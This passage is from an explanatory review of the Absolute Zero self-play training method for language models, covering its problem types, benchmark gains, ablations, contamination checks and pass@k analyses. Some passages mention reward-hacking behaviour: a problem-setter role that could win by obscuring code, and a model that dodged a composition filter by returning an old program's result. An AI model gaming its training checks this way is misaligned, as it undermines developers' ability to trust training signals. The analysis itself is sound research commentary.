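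*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) discusses how a problem-setter could exploit this. In the paper's game, one role changes a body of code and the other has to find and fix the change. The setter could win by obscuring the code so thoroughly that the solver can't find the change and learns nothing. Even with fewer options, the setter could adjust difficulty through a single setting, such as the length of a multiplication, and neglect everything else the solver needs to learn.

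Under AZR's scheme, a somewhat obscure problem can earn a reward, but not one so obscure that the model never solves it. The Llama model once generated a plan for an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted" function, in a passage that also raised safety concerns.

### Problem designs that disappointed

Zhao and colleagues tried a fourth problem type based on errors. The proposer wrote a program that would crash, and the solver had to predict the error type. For example, asking Python for the sixth item of a three-item list raises an `IndexError`. Adding these problems made no noticeable difference to later test results and took more computation, so the researchers dropped them. The problems may have added little because predicting an error is mostly deduction, in which the solver traces the program until something goes wrong. Python also has only a few common error types, so the answers are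 fairly easy to guess.

The attempt to build new programs out of old ones failed because the model often just returned an old program's result, $g(x)$. The researchers' filter didn't catch this because it only checked that a new program used all the old ones supplied. The researchers suggest running both programs and penalising the new one if the results are the same. The model could probably still avoid the penalty, for instance by returning $g(x)+1$.

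The design also limited which programs AZR could combine. A new program could draw on up to three earlier ones, but only those that weren't themselves composites. That left much less room for difficulty to grow from one generation to the next.

Two other experiments changed the programs after the proposer had written them. One removed comments and docstrings (the descriptions programmers put at the top of a function). This lowered performance, probably because the solver lost useful hints. In deduction and abduction, the proposer can pass information to the solver only through the code, whereas induction has a separate message. The proposer also used comments as planning notes while writing, so removing them afterwards hid the plan from the solver but didn't stop the proposer from planning. The hints aren't always reliable, since nothing checks that a comment matches the code. A solver that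 relied on the comments in the matrix program would look for a transformation that doesn't exist.

The other experiment removed *global variables*, which are values defined outside the function. These sometimes leaked the answer, especially in problems that ask for an input. If the digit-sum program came with the line `example = 472` above the function, a solver looking for an input that returns 26 could copy 472. Removing the variables noticeably lowered performance on the self-play problems, even though Zhao and colleagues had expected problems with leaked answers to waste computation.

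The Absolute Zero paper offers two possible explanations. The first is that the proposer receives its reward for the altered program, not the one it wrote, which makes the reward harder to learn from. For example, if a function depends on a global variable, removing the variable could make a working program crash. The second is that the solver still reasons its way to the answer it can see, and may learn from doing so. The paper compares this to STaR, an earlier method in which a model sees the right answer and writes reasoning that leads to it. The comparison is imperfect because STaR hides the answer again when it trains the model on that reasoning, while AZR keeps it in view, so training can also reinforce copying.

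The drop may have a simpler cause, since the researchers report it on the loop's own problems, which become harder when the answers disappear. A lower score on those problems doesn't show that the model learned less.

In the end, AZR strips comments and global variables only from the seed programs. The learnability reward limits the damage from leaks in later programs, since the proposer gets no reward for a problem that a leak makes trivial.

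### How the solver approached each type

The solver developed different habits for the three problem types, and the length of its answers changed in different ways:

| Type | Typical approach | Length of answers | Growth during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Steps through the code and records intermediate values | Shorter | Modest |
| Abduction | Guesses an input, traces the program and tries again | Shorter | Largest |
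| Induction | Writes a program and checks it against the examples | Longest | Modest |

The longest answers, those for induction, are therefore not the ones that grew most. Induction answers are probably long because they contain a complete program and often a check of every example. *Absolute Zero* instead attributes their length to the solver's repeated guessing of inputs, but that happens in abduction and explains the growth in answer length there much better.

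Answers could get longer because the problems get harder or because the solver changes how it works. Chae and colleagues tested this on deduction problems and found that the trained model varied its answer length with difficulty more than its base model did, writing less for easy problems and more for hard ones. So training changed how the solver works, at least on deduction problems. They didn't run the test on abduction, where answer length grew the most. AZR also penalizes wrong answers less per token when they are long, which may encourage longer answers.

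On induction tasks, the solver often wrote its plan into the program as comments, with a few lines of code under each step. Zhao and colleagues compare this to ReAct, a prompting method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. They think letting models write such notes might help with long answers in other fields.

The plans aren't always good. In the printed example, from the 14-billion-parameter coder model, the program multiplies the odd numbers in a list and adds up the digits of the product. It then adds this digit sum to each even number and subtracts it from each odd one. Two of its seven steps don't affect the output. The program calculates the sum of the odd numbers but never uses it, and it reverses their order before multiplying them, which can't change the product.

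The solver also sometimes mixed languages. While tracing the program that finds pairs with a given product, it switched from English to Chinese mid-sentence to explain how the loops avoid repeated pairs. Its answer was correct, and AZR's reward doesn't depend on the language of the reasoning.

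## How much did the models improve?

The best 7-billion-parameter (7B) model trained with AZR raised its overall score on nine coding and mathematics tests from 40.2% to 50.4%. Its mathematics average rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, even though the model had practised only on Python problems. These are 2025 results for small models, and newer small models can score much higher. The AZR model scored 20% on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, while *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports an average of about 70% for OLMo-3-7B-Think, which is the same size.

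### The tests and the main results

Three of the nine tests are in coding. In HumanEval+ and MBPP+, the model writes short Python functions that fit a description, and in LiveCodeBench it solves newer and harder contest problems. The six mathematics tests are the 2024 AIME; the 2025 AIME; the easier 2023 AMC; MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems; Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions; and OlympiadBench.

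Each model answered each question once, using *greedy decoding*, which always chooses the most probable next token. The overall score is the average of the coding average and the mathematics average. Each coding test therefore counts for a sixth of the total and each mathematics test for a twelfth.

*Absolute Zero* describes all nine tests as out-of-distribution, or unlike the training problems. That description fits the mathematics tests but overstates how different the coding tests are, because an induction problem whose message describes the whole program is much the same exercise as a HumanEval+ question.

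The best 7B model started from Qwen2.5-Coder, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with extra training on code:

| Test | Before AZR | After AZR | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 80.5 | 83.5 | +3.0 |
| MBPP+ | 69.3 | 69.6 | +0.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 19.9 | 31.7 | +11.8 |
| **Coding average** | 56.6 | 61.6 | +5.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 20.0 | +13.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 3.3 | 10.0 | +6.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 40.0 | 57.5 | +17.5 |
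| MATH500 | 54.0 | 72.6 | +18.6 |
| Minerva | 17.3 | 36.4 | +19.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 21.9 | 38.2 | +16.3 |
| **Mathematics average** | 23.9 | 39.1 | +15.2 |
| **Overall** | 40.2 | 50.4 | +10.2 |

The gains in the table are differences between the scores, and some don't match the gains printed in the paper. *Absolute Zero* lists the MATH500 gain as 22.6, though the scores differ by 18.6, and, in one figure, the overall gain as 10.5.

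More than three quarters of the coding gain comes from LiveCodeBench. The gain on MBPP+ is one more correct answer out of 378 questions. But in mathematics, the model improved on every test, and by a lot on most of them.

The general 7B base model, which had no extra training on code, improved less. Its overall score rose from 39.8 to 46.8, with mathematics up from 27.5 to 38.4 and coding from 52.0 to 55.2. Its HumanEval+ score fell from 73.2 to 71.3, a loss of three questions out of 164, which could easily be chance. But the general 14B model fell from 78.0 to 70.7 on the same test, a loss of twelve questions, while its LiveCodeBench score rose from 21.7 to 35.2. The coder models improved on HumanEval+ at every size. So AZR may make a general model somewhat less reliable on simple coding requests even as it gets better at contest problems, though one run at each size isn't enough to be sure.

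The gains have some independent support. Chae and colleagues used AZR's code with the 3B and 7B coder models and found that the trained models beat their base models on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and AIME when each model had only a few attempts at a question. They measured this with *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. With many attempts, the base models caught up and moved slightly ahead, but this lead was not statistically significant.

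### Larger models and another model family

Zhao and colleagues ran AZR on six base models. Five belong to the Qwen2.5 family, and the sixth is Meta's Llama 3.1.

| Base model | Overall before | Overall after | Coding gain | Mathematics gain | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 coder, 3B | 35.0 | 40.7 | +3.7 | +7.7 | +5.7 |
| Qwen2.5 coder, 7B | 40.2 | 50.4 | +5.0 | +15.2 | +10.2 |
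| Qwen2.5 coder, 14B | 40.1 | 53.3 | +3.6 | +22.8 | +13.2 |
| Qwen2.5 general, 7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | +3.2 | +10.9 | +7.0 |
| Qwen2.5 general, 14B | 42.1 | 50.1 | +2.8 | +13.3 | +8.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | +3.1 | +3.4 | +3.2 |

*Absolute Zero* concludes from the three coder models that bigger base models gain more, and suggests that the method will keep benefiting from scale. The overall gains rise with size, from 5.7 to 10.2 to 13.2 points, but the trend comes entirely from mathematics. In coding, the 14B coder model gained slightly less than the 3B one. The trend is also much weaker in the two general models, which the paper leaves out of this comparison. Doubling their size from 7B to 14B added one point to the gain.

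The 14B coder model's starting score also looks suspiciously low. The model averaged 20.2 in mathematics, below the 7B model's 23.9. It got none of the 60 AIME questions right, while the 3B model got two, and it scored 10.7 on Minerva, compared with the 3B model's 18.4. A larger model from the same family would normally be better at mathematics, so the test probably understated its ability.

How a tester presents a question can easily change a model's score by this much. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the general Qwen2.5-7B base model on MATH500 with and without its chat template, the set of markers that normally separates a user's message from the reply. The same model scored 67.6% without the template and 40.0% with it.

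The 14B coder model gained 7.6 points more in mathematics than the 7B one. About half of that difference comes from the 14B model's higher final score and half from its lower starting score. The final overall scores give more reason for caution about the benefits of scaling, because the 7B model finished 9.7 points above the 3B model but only 2.9 below the 14B.

On tests close to the training problems, such as predicting a program's output, the 3B model levelled off after about 200 steps while the two larger models kept improving.

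Llama 3.1 gained the least. Nearly all of its coding gain came from LiveCodeBench, where it went from 0.0 to 8.5. A model that solves 53.7% of MBPP+ should manage at least a few contest problems, so the zero may also reflect trouble with the answer format. In mathematics, Llama rose from 3.4 to 6.8. Zhao and colleagues attribute the small gains to a weaker starting point, which is plausible. But Llama is the only model they tested from outside the Qwen family, so the experiments can't separate the effect of a weaker start from other differences between the families.

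### The lead over models trained on human problems

*Absolute Zero* claims in its conference abstract the best overall results among models trained in the zero setting, ahead of rivals that learned from tens of thousands of human-made examples. The evidence is a 1.8-point lead at the 7B size. AZR's coder model scored 50.4, and the best rival, Open-Reasoner-Zero, scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 problems in mathematics and science.

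However, AZR's 1.8-point lead is between models trained from different base models. Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the general Qwen2.5-7B, while the leading AZR model started from the coder version. When AZR also started from the general model, it scored 46.8, which is 3.6 points lower than from the coder version and 1.8 points behind Open-Reasoner-Zero.

One could defend the original comparison. The two base models had almost the same overall score before training (40.2 and 39.8), and a method that trains on code can reasonably start from a model that is good at code. But nobody ran Open-Reasoner-Zero's training on the coder model, so we don't know whether it would have gained from the switch too. The fairest comparisons are between models with the same starting point:

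| Base model | Trained on human-made problems | Overall score | AZR's overall score | AZR's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, general | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 48.6 | 46.8 | −1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general | SimpleRL-Zoo | 46.3 | 46.8 | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, coder | AceCoder, better of two versions | 44.3 | 50.4 | +6.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SimpleRL-Zoo | 20.5 | 19.2 | −1.3 |

AZR wins clearly on the coder model, wins narrowly in one of the general comparisons, and loses the other two. The result is weaker than the abstract suggests, but still notable because AZR used no human-made problems and scored within two points of the rivals that beat it.

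The claimed lead in coding is even smaller. AZR's coder model averaged 61.6, and CodeR1, which was trained on 12,000 human-made coding problems, averaged 61.3. Added up across the three tests, the difference is worth one and a half HumanEval+ questions. CodeR1 also started from a different model, a version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions.

*Absolute Zero* makes a stronger case for how well practice on code carries over to mathematics. AZR raised the mathematics average by 10.9 points for the general 7B model and 15.2 for the coder. A fair comparison for the coder is with the two AceCoder models, which started from the same base but trained on human-made coding problems. They gained much less, 3.6 and 4.6 points. The average gain across all six models trained on human-made problems was only 0.65, but this exaggerates the contrast because the other four began from instruction-tuned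 models, which already scored about 37 in mathematics and had less left to gain.

Qwen's own instruction-tuned 7B model scored 46.7, practically the same as the 46.8 AZR reached from the same base. According to *Absolute Zero*, Qwen's developers trained their model on a million worked examples and 150,000 reinforcement learning problems. It is impressive that AZR matched it on these tests without any such data. But AZR improved the general base model's scores only about as much as ordinary training already had, and an instruction-tuned model can do many things that these tests don't measure.

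The starting scores may also have been too low, which would inflate the gains. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models and found that most of them significantly underreported how well the models did before training. In some cases, the trained model did worse than the original model did when properly tested.

For AZR's general 7B model, this doesn't seem to be a serious problem. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested several of the same models on the same six mathematics tests. They ran the AIME and AMC tests ten times and the others three times. Averaging their results gives figures close to the ones in the AZR paper:

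| Model | Mathematics average in *Absolute Zero* | Mathematics average from repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 27.5 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 37.0 | 37.2 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 38.5 | 37.7 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 41.6 | 43.0 |

If anything, the AZR paper scored the base model slightly too high and Open-Reasoner-Zero slightly too low. Hochlehnert and colleagues did not retest the coder models, whose starting scores are more doubtful.

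### How much of this could be chance?

Each AIME test has 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points. The coder model's rise from 6.7 to 20.0 on AIME 2024 means it answered six questions correctly instead of two. The AMC test has 40 questions, worth 2.5 points each. Together, the two AIME tests and the AMC test have 100 questions and make up a quarter of the overall score.

A standard formula gives a sense of the uncertainty. If a model has a probability $p$ of answering a question correctly and the test has $n$ questions, the standard error of its score is

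$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a score of 20% on 30 questions, that is 7.3 points. Combining all nine tests with their proper weights gives about 1.3 points for one model's overall score and about 1.8 for the difference between two models. (This treats the two models' results as independent. They answered the same questions, so the true figure is probably a bit lower.)

AZR's gains of 7.0 and 10.2 points on the 7B models are much too large to be due to luck in which questions were on the tests. But AZR leads Open-Reasoner-Zero by only about one standard error, and trails it by about as much when both start from the same base model, so the scores don't show which method is better.

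The formula accounts only for the choice of questions, but a model's score also changes from one run to the next. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine reasoning models 20 times each with different random seeds, and scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and 13 on AMC. They recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests this small. Averaged scores can still vary. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), one unchanged model's scores on AIME 2024 had a mean of 27.7% and a standard deviation of 2.0 points, even though each score was an average of eight attempts per question.

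Zhao and colleagues used greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling, to make their results reproducible, but in practice it isn't fully reproducible. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$, and changing the hardware or the number of questions processed together can change the order of the additions. When two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

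Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured this effect by running the same models with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups that differed in hardware and batch size. With the common 16-bit format BF16, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B's scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 points on AIME 2024 and 0.8 on MATH500. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes much longer reasoning, the standard deviation on AIME was 9.2 points. With more precise 32-bit arithmetic, the variation on AIME practically disappeared. AZR's models lengthen their answers during training, so they are probably somewhat more sensitive to rounding than their base models.

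*Absolute Zero* gives one score for each trained model, without error bars, so we can't tell how much the score would change if the model were trained again with the same settings. Testing the same trained model repeatedly would not show this either. The variation can be large. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which describes the fine-tuning of a 35-billion-parameter model, changing only the random seed made more difference than any change to the data or training recipe. AZR was trained differently, so the size of the effect may not be the same, but the result is a good reason not to read much into small gaps. Zhao and colleagues point out that the 7B coder model started 3.6 points behind the general one in mathematics and finished 0.7 ahead. The coder model gained substantially on the general one, but its final lead amounts to little more than one AIME question.

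### Had the models seen the questions before?

A base model may have read a public test, including its answers, during pretraining. Wu and colleagues checked for this by giving models the first 60% of each MATH500 problem and asking them to continue. Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 21.2% of cases, which it could hardly have done without having seen the text. Llama 3.1 8B did so in 3.8%.

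| Test | Qwen2.5-7B completes the problem exactly | Llama 3.1 8B completes it exactly | AZR's gain, 7B coder model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 21.2% | 3.8% | +18.6 |
| AMC | 33.7% | 0% | +17.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3% | 0% | +13.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | +6.7 |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0% | +19.1 |

(The AMC figures come from a larger set of 83 problems; AZR used 40.) The scores on MATH500, AMC and AIME 2024 are therefore doubtful, and they make up half of the mathematics average for every Qwen model. AIME 2025 took place after Qwen2.5's release, and Minerva also appears uncontaminated.

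Contamination can raise a model's score before training as well as after, so it doesn't necessarily inflate the gain. It does so when training makes the model better at recalling answers it already knew. Wu and colleagues showed that this can happen. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the family's mathematics model, with random rewards, its MATH500 score still rose noticeably, while Llama's did not. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have seen, only correct rewards brought reliable improvement. They attribute the MATH500 gain to the model learning the expected answer format from random-reward training, which let it retrieve memorised answers.

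Others read the evidence differently. Interconnects' newsletter article *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* cites a finding that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate when someone changes the numbers in well-known test problems, which it couldn't do if it had only memorised the answers. It may instead have been trained on many altered versions of the same questions. Either way, a higher MATH500 score is weak evidence that a Qwen2.5 model has become better at reasoning.

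AZR's gains on the cleaner tests are more convincing. The general 7B model gained 10.0 points on AIME 2025 and 13.2 on Minerva, an average of 11.6, slightly more than its average gain across all six mathematics tests. The AIME 2024 exam may have been in Qwen2.5's training data, but the 2025 exam couldn't have been. After AZR training, the four Qwen models with 7 or 14 billion parameters together answered 14 more questions correctly on the 2024 exam and 16 more on the 2025 exam. If recall were driving the gains, the improvement should have been larger on the 2024 exam. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that pattern in several other models trained with reinforcement learning, whose gains on AIME 2024 mostly failed to carry over to AIME 2025.

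Wu and colleagues did not examine OlympiadBench, any of the coding tests or the coder models. Qwen's developers built the coder models on Qwen2.5, so they may well have the same problem. HumanEval and MBPP, the sources of two of the three coding tests, have been public since 2021. But AZR gained little on either, so any contamination there would be more likely to hide an improvement than to create one.

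## Which parts of the loop produce the improvement?

Zhao and colleagues tested the parts of AZR by removing them one at a time and retraining the model, a procedure called *ablation*. They did this only for the general 7B model because their computing resources were limited.

| Version | Coding | Mathematics | Overall | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 | – |
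| Deduction problems only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 | 50% |
| No induction problems | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 | 57% |
| No past examples in the proposer's prompt | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 | 57% |
| Training for the solver only | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 | 80% |
| Full AZR | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 | 100% |

The versions differ mostly in mathematics. Their coding averages are within a point of each other, while their mathematics averages range from 32.0 to 38.4. Even the weakest version, which practised only predicting outputs, achieved half of the overall gain.

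*Absolute Zero* concludes that "all components are essential for general reasoning", which is too strong. Each score comes from one training run. The difference between two models has a standard error of about 1.8 points from the choice of test questions alone, by the formula used earlier for the main scores. Training only the solver lowered the score by 1.4 points, which is less than one standard error. The losses of 3.0 and 3.5 points are nearly twice the standard error, so they are probably real, but variation between training runs could account for part of them.

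The comparison of problem types may also mix the effect of less variety with that of less practice. If each type kept its usual batch of 64, the deduction-only run used 128 responses per update instead of 384, and the paper mentions no adjustment for this. A run with 192 deduction problems per step would have separated the two effects. There is also little evidence that abduction matters, since adding it to deduction raised the overall score by only half a point, and no run left out abduction alone.

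### Does the model need to learn to ask?

The ablations give good support to the claim that a model can learn from problems it writes, but much less to the claim that it has to learn to write better ones. Training only the solver still produced four fifths of the gain. Zhao and colleagues accept that training the proposer "may not be the most critical factor for now".

The proposer in that version still changed during training, though, because it shares its parameters with the solver. It may have become better at writing programs because the model became better at reading them. A cleaner test would train the solver only on a fixed set of problems that the base model wrote beforehand. *Absolute Zero* reports no such run, so we don't know how much the model gains from having new problems at every step.

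Training the proposer also takes a lot of compute. A version that trains only the solver could skip the eight attempts at each new problem. The last 1.4 points, if they are real, may therefore require most of the text the model generates, and the paper doesn't compare the two versions at equal compute.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that the proposer and solver roles interfere with each other, because training one set of parameters for two jobs can make the model worse at both. If they are right, a separate proposer might contribute more to the improvement.

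The past examples in the proposer's prompt seem to matter more than the proposer's training. Without them, the model wrote every deduction and abduction problem from the same fixed prompt, and its mathematics average fell by 5.3 points. Zhao and colleagues think the examples help the proposer cover a wider range of problems. This is plausible, since with a fixed prompt, only random sampling varies the problems.

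Chae and colleagues nevertheless call the proposer "the critical component for improvement". They found that its problems got harder over time, which suggests that it helps. But when they left the proposer untrained, they reported only how varied the model's writing was, not how well it scored. The ablation by Zhao and colleagues is a more direct test, and its result is evidence against the claim that the proposer is critical.

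### Different starting problems and newer examples

In another trial, Zhao and colleagues filled the starting buffer with programs from a dataset based on LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. The model did better on coding tests at first than in the normal loop, but levelled off at about the same point. Its mathematics scores were lower. The paper gives no figures for either result.

The early lead in coding would naturally fade as the model's own problems filled the buffers. The lower mathematics scores are harder to explain. Zhao and colleagues suggest that problems the model wrote itself may be a better starting point for mathematical reasoning. For that to have a lasting effect, each set of examples would have to influence the next. The difference in mathematics scores could also be due to chance.

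The team also tried showing the proposer recent problems more often than old ones and observed what they call "potential collapse", which they don't describe further. A likely cause is that the proposer writes problems similar to the ones it sees, so if most of those come from the last few steps, each set of examples may be narrower than the one before. Choosing uniformly from the whole buffer keeps older problems among the examples. The examples then lag behind the model's ability, as described earlier, but that lag may help keep the loop stable.

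### How AZR changes the model

Chae and colleagues also compared the way AZR changes the model with what happens in other kinds of training.

The fall in entropy described earlier is typical of RLVR. In the 3B model, entropy fell more slowly when only the solver was trained. Chae and colleagues suggest that training both roles doubles the pressure on the model to produce less varied outputs. That could become a problem for AZR, which relies on random variation to find new problems and to occasionally solve hard ones.

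They also measured *update sparsity*, the share of parameters that are exactly the same after training as before:

$$S=1-\frac{\text{number of parameters that changed}}{\text{total number of parameters}}$$

| Training | Unchanged in the 3B coder model | Unchanged in the 7B coder model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's own instruction tuning | 7.1% | 3.4% |
| AZR | 58.6% | 45.7% |
| AceCoder (RLVR) | – | 94.2% |
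| Another public RLVR model | 98.0% | 97.9% |

AZR changes the model more than ordinary RLVR, which changes very little, but less than supervised fine-tuning, which changes nearly everything. Chae and colleagues attribute this to the model both generating new data and learning from it.

Rounding may explain why some parameters appear unchanged. Developers often store parameters in the 16-bit BF16 format. Near 0.02, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a parameter may have to move by 0.00006 before the stored number changes. At AZR's learning rate, that takes roughly 60 steps in the same direction. The share of unchanged parameters therefore depends on the learning rate and the length of the run, and the developers of the other models chose their own settings. Training all the models for the same number of steps at the same learning rate would make the comparison more informative.

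The alternative reward that they tested, which peaks when the solver succeeds half the time, has this formula:

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \bar r=0 \text{ or } \bar r=1\\[2pt] 1-2\,|\bar r-0.5| & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For a problem solved once in eight attempts, the alternative formula gives a reward of 0.25, while AZR's gives 0.875. Switching formulas had little effect on entropy. R-Zero uses a similar reward successfully, so Chae and colleagues conclude that the exact form of the reward matters less than other parts of these systems. Their conclusion is consistent with the small drop in performance when the proposer isn't trained at all. The 2% drop in validation accuracy comes from a single comparison and is too little evidence to show that AZR's formula is better.

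### An independent attempt to reproduce AZR

Lucy Wingard, Gareth Tan and Lily Li built the small replication mentioned earlier for ARENA 5.0, a course in AI safety engineering. Its problems were about inverses modulo a prime number. In a typical problem, the model might have to find the number that leaves a remainder of 1 when you multiply it by 3 and divide by 7. (The answer is 5, because $3\times5=15=2\times7+1$.) The team limited the size of the prime, which let them begin with problems that the model solved about 25% of the time. They also reduced the length of responses and the number of attempts, and had to fix various bugs.

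The rise in accuracy over the run is little evidence that the solver learned from self-made problems. Wingard explains that when the proposer formatted a problem badly, the program gave the solver one that the team had generated in advance. The proposer learned the format only near the end, so the solver was probably practising on the team's problems for most of the run, as in ordinary RLVR.

Wingard wanted to try a longer run, a bigger model and general Python programs next. She also wanted to use a non-Qwen model, because research published during the project suggested that Qwen models could improve even with meaningless rewards.

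### New reasoning or more reliable reasoning?

A model's score can rise because it solves problems that were previously beyond it, or because it more reliably solves those it used to get right only occasionally. Researchers try to tell these apart by comparing pass@k at small and large values of $k$. If the chance of success on one attempt is $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

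$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a test has two problems, and training makes the model much better at one while it stops solving the other altogether:

| | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer. But it can solve only one of the two problems, while the base model could solve both given enough attempts.

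In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base or instruction-tuned models with versions of the same models trained by RLVR. Four members of the team, including Andrew Zhao, also worked on AZR. Across mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a 32B base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 while pass@256 fell.

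Yue and colleagues also measured *perplexity*, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. For two AIME problems, the trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model, so the base model could easily have produced them itself. They conclude that RLVR makes the model more likely to follow reasoning paths it could already produce. Training on a stronger model's worked solutions, by contrast, raised the pass@k curve at every number of attempts.

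One objection is that a model with enough attempts can get lucky. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME questions it had answered correctly. Leaving out one ambiguous case, they found valid reasoning for five of the six. That's a small sample, but the same pattern appeared in coding, where it's almost impossible to pass all the tests by guessing.

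Yue and colleagues didn't test AZR, but Chae and colleagues did, allowing up to 512 attempts per question in coding and 2,048 on AIME. AZR helped when the number of attempts was small, and the base models' slight lead at large numbers was not statistically significant. The coding results are more informative, because 2,048 uniformly random guesses at an AIME question would include the right answer 87% of the time. Chae and colleagues think AZR may preserve the base model's range better than ordinary RLVR, perhaps because the problems keep changing, but they didn't run the same test on an ordinary RLVR model, so this is a guess.

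The direct evidence shows that AZR makes these models more reliable. It doesn't show that they can solve problems they couldn't solve before, and it doesn't clearly show that they have lost the ability to solve any.

### Is there a limit in principle?

Chae and colleagues also give a formal argument that AZR can't go beyond its base model. They describe each update as a reweighting of the answers the model already gives. If the current model gives answer $y$ to problem $x$ with probability $\pi_t(y\mid x)$, the next one gives it with probability

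$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)\,w_t(y,x)}{Z_t(x)}$$

where $w_t$ is a weight based on the reward and $Z_t$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer with probability zero stays at zero, whatever its weight. If the base model gives every correct answer a probability of zero, no amount of AZR training can produce one. The only ways out are to bring in answers from elsewhere, to force exploration, or to change the model or its tools.

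The mathematics is right, but the conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Language models almost never give a possible answer a probability of exactly zero. Chae and colleagues address this with a second version, in which the total probability of very unlikely answers can grow by at most a fixed factor in each step. But even a factor of 1.05 would allow that probability to grow about 40 billion times over 500 steps.

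The argument also treats every problem separately, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them. Practice on one problem can therefore change the answers to another, including answers the model never sampled. AZR's mathematics scores improved even though the loop never trained on the test questions, which could not have happened if each update only reweighted the answers to the problem being practised.

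For long problems, there isn't much difference between reliability and new ability. Suppose a solution needs 300 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.9. The chance of a complete solution is $0.9^{300}$, or about 2 in 100 trillion, which is too small for any test to distinguish from zero. If training raises the reliability of each step to 0.99, the chance becomes 4.9%. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now sometimes solve a problem it would almost never have solved before. This calculation is simplified, because real mistakes aren't independent and a model can sometimes correct them. Most pass@k studies use short problems, which would not show this effect.

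A more practical obstacle is that training has no correct answers to reinforce when every attempt fails. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to get around this with worked reasoning from a teacher. They gave each model 256 attempts at each problem and selected 10 problems it could barely solve and 10 just beyond its reach. The model learned from the teacher's reasoning on these 20 problems, then trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. They ran the whole process three times.

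Across five Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models, average pass@256 on three mathematics tests rose 9.8 points above the starting models. Plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. A little outside help can therefore push small models past the limit that Yue and colleagues found. Cai and colleagues also cite studies in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning did the same without a teacher.

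AZR has no teacher, but its proposer could in principle act as one by writing a sequence of easier problems that lead up to a hard one. The learnability reward encourages problems that the solver can only just manage, whether or not they prepare it for a particular harder problem. The pass@k results give no sign that the loop has found such a sequence on its own.

### Improvement from meaningless rewards

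*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) was the research that worried Wingard. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its MATH-500 score still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. In a summary, they report that several kinds of bad reward, including rewards for wrong answers, gave gains of 15 to 20 points or more.

Shao and colleagues start their explanation with what they call *code reasoning*, in which the model writes Python while working on a mathematics problem, although it can't run the code. Qwen2.5-Math did this 65% of the time before training and more than 90% afterwards. The researchers argue that the clip in GRPO tends to strengthen whatever the model was already likely to do, which happened to be useful in Qwen's case. The same random rewards often did nothing for Llama or OLMo, an open model family from the Allen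 Institute for AI.

If this is right, it could also explain AZR's results. Deduction problems require working through Python without running it, so AZR may have strengthened a habit that already helped Qwen with mathematics. That would fit AZR's larger gains on Qwen than on Llama, and also the contrast with AceCoder, which trained the same coder model to write programs and improved its mathematics much less. But Shao and colleagues didn't test AZR or its base models, and their account of the clip doesn't seem to apply to AZR, where the clip probably has no effect.

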